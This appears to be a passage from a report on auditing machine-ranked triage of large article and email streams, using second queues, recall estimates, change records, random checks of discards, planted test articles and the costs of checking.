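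A second queue can catch articles that the main ranking undervalues, provided it ranks them on different principles, such as how unusual they are. However, analysts need time to read it, and someone has to maintain another system. Voshell, Guarino and colleagues (2014) wrote that automated aids had largely failed to help intelligence analysts balance narrowing and broadening their analysis. In *Aiding the Intelligence Analyst*, Patterson, Woods and colleagues (2001) designed mock-ups of tools for analysts, including one for critiquing searches and another for finding updates. Both works show why analysts might need a second view of the material, but there seems to be no direct evidence that a second queue provides it.

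If the second ranking covers all the material, it can also help estimate recall. Suppose the main queue contains 150 important articles and the second contains 20, 15 of which are also in the main queue. This suggests that the main queue's recall is 75%. There would then be about 200 important articles in all, 45 of them in neither queue. This assumes that the two rankings' mistakes are independent. If they tend to miss the same articles, the true recall is lower.

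Finally, the team can record who changed the criteria or the cut-off, when and why. Otherwise, the agenda can change gradually without anyone remembering a decision to change it. If the hit rate rises from 30% to 40%, the record might show that someone raised the cut-off that month, so the software may be no better than before. The record should also include updates to the LLM, because a supplier's new version can reorder the queue even though nobody on the team chose to change it.

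Each entry takes a few minutes. The team could also keep 500 old articles and rescore them after every change. If the auction notice's rank among a full month's articles, estimated from this sample, fell from 400th to 4,000th, someone could investigate that day. Nobody seems to have tested whether such records improve triage, and a record can't show whether the original criteria were sensible.

### A month with 300,000 articles

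Consider an invented scanning team that receives 300,000 articles a month, about as many as Dstl's pipeline handles, and has time to read 800. It could divide its readings like this:

| Source of the article | Readings | What the readings can detect | What they will probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main queue | 600 | Useful articles with high scores, and articles scored too high | Useful articles with low scores |
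| Outliers | 100 | Unusual articles that the main ranking undervalues | New developments that the software places in a familiar group |
| Random checks of the discards | 95 | A filter that rejects useful articles in large numbers | A few useful articles among hundreds of thousands |
| Planted articles | 5 | Readers who overlook a known kind of important article | Kinds of event that nobody thought to plant |

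The team shuffles all 800 articles into one list and hides their scores and sources, so readers can't tell a random article from a top-scoring one and useful articles don't become rare towards the end. After recording a judgement, the reader sees the score and can change her mind. The planted articles carry false low scores, so the team can check whether she recognised their value and whether she changed her mind after seeing the score. A team that has to issue warnings within hours shouldn't shuffle its list, because it needs to read the most urgent articles first.

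If the hit rate in the main queue fell steadily from 50% at the top to 10% at the 600th article, the queue would yield 180 useful articles. If the rate then stayed at 10%, reading another 200 articles from that queue would yield 20 more. The checks would therefore take a quarter of the reading time, but the team would miss only a tenth of the useful articles it could have found, and perhaps less if some of the outliers are useful.

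The outliers need their own ranking. If 60,000 articles fit no group, the team can read only one in 600. The team might have another company's LLM score each article by how much it would matter if true, which would cost $600 at a cent each. This might turn up the auction notice, but it would miss the three reports of exported trays if the clustering software had already put them in a large group about bankruptcies.

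If 5% of the discarded articles were useful, the 95 random checks would almost certainly find at least one. But if only 600 of the discarded articles were useful, the team would find none in about five months out of six. Even if a year of random checks found no useful articles, the discards could still contain nearly 800 each month, more than four times as many as the team finds in the main queue.

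The planted articles add up to 60 a year. If readers recognise 48 of them, their true recognition rate for articles of that kind is probably between 68% and 89%.

The team can use these results to adjust how it divides its reading. If the 100 outliers regularly yield more finds than the last 100 articles in the main queue, the team should read more outliers and fewer articles from the main queue. A single outlier may matter more than several routine finds, so the team should consider the importance of its finds as well as their number. It should keep the random checks even if they yield little, because their purpose is to measure how well the filter works.

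The random checks also supply some of the error rates that the loss rule needs, since they record how the machine and a person independently classified the same article. A later review would have to establish which was right. Nearly all of these articles will be unimportant, so they can show how often people raise false alarms but provide little evidence of how often people miss something important.

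### When checking costs too much

Checking uses up time that triage was meant to save, but a security team could limit this by reviewing a random tenth of the emails its agent clears, with the verdicts hidden. Bono makes a similar argument about the emails his agent cleared, though he compared reviewing all of them with reviewing none. For every 100 cleared emails, reviewing a tenth would take about 24 minutes at his Control group's pace. The sample would usually catch no threats, but over several months it would show whether the agent's all-clears were still 95% correct.

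The objection is weak where triage saves a lot of work. Bondi and colleagues estimate that their system would cut the time to review a month's wildlife photographs from 302 hours to about three. Spending another three hours on checks would still save about 296 hours.

The invented team differs because it reads 800 articles a month with or without checks, so each check replaces another reading. If the hit rate were still 40% at the 600th article and stayed there, the team would miss about 80 useful articles by using 200 readings for checks. It would already know that it was leaving useful material unread, and more readers would help more than random checks.

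The objection also holds when an organisation demands proof of high recall. In the earlier example with 10,000 documents, an analyst needed about 3,700 readings to confirm 90% recall. This team would need more than four months to do that many, even if it read nothing else, and the collection is only one-thirtieth the size of its monthly intake.

Even a quick check wastes time if nobody will act on the results. Before starting the check, the team should decide what it would do if five of the 95 random articles turned out to be useful. It might lower the cut-off, rewrite the criteria or ask for another reader. If it would do none of these, it should read 95 articles from the main queue instead.
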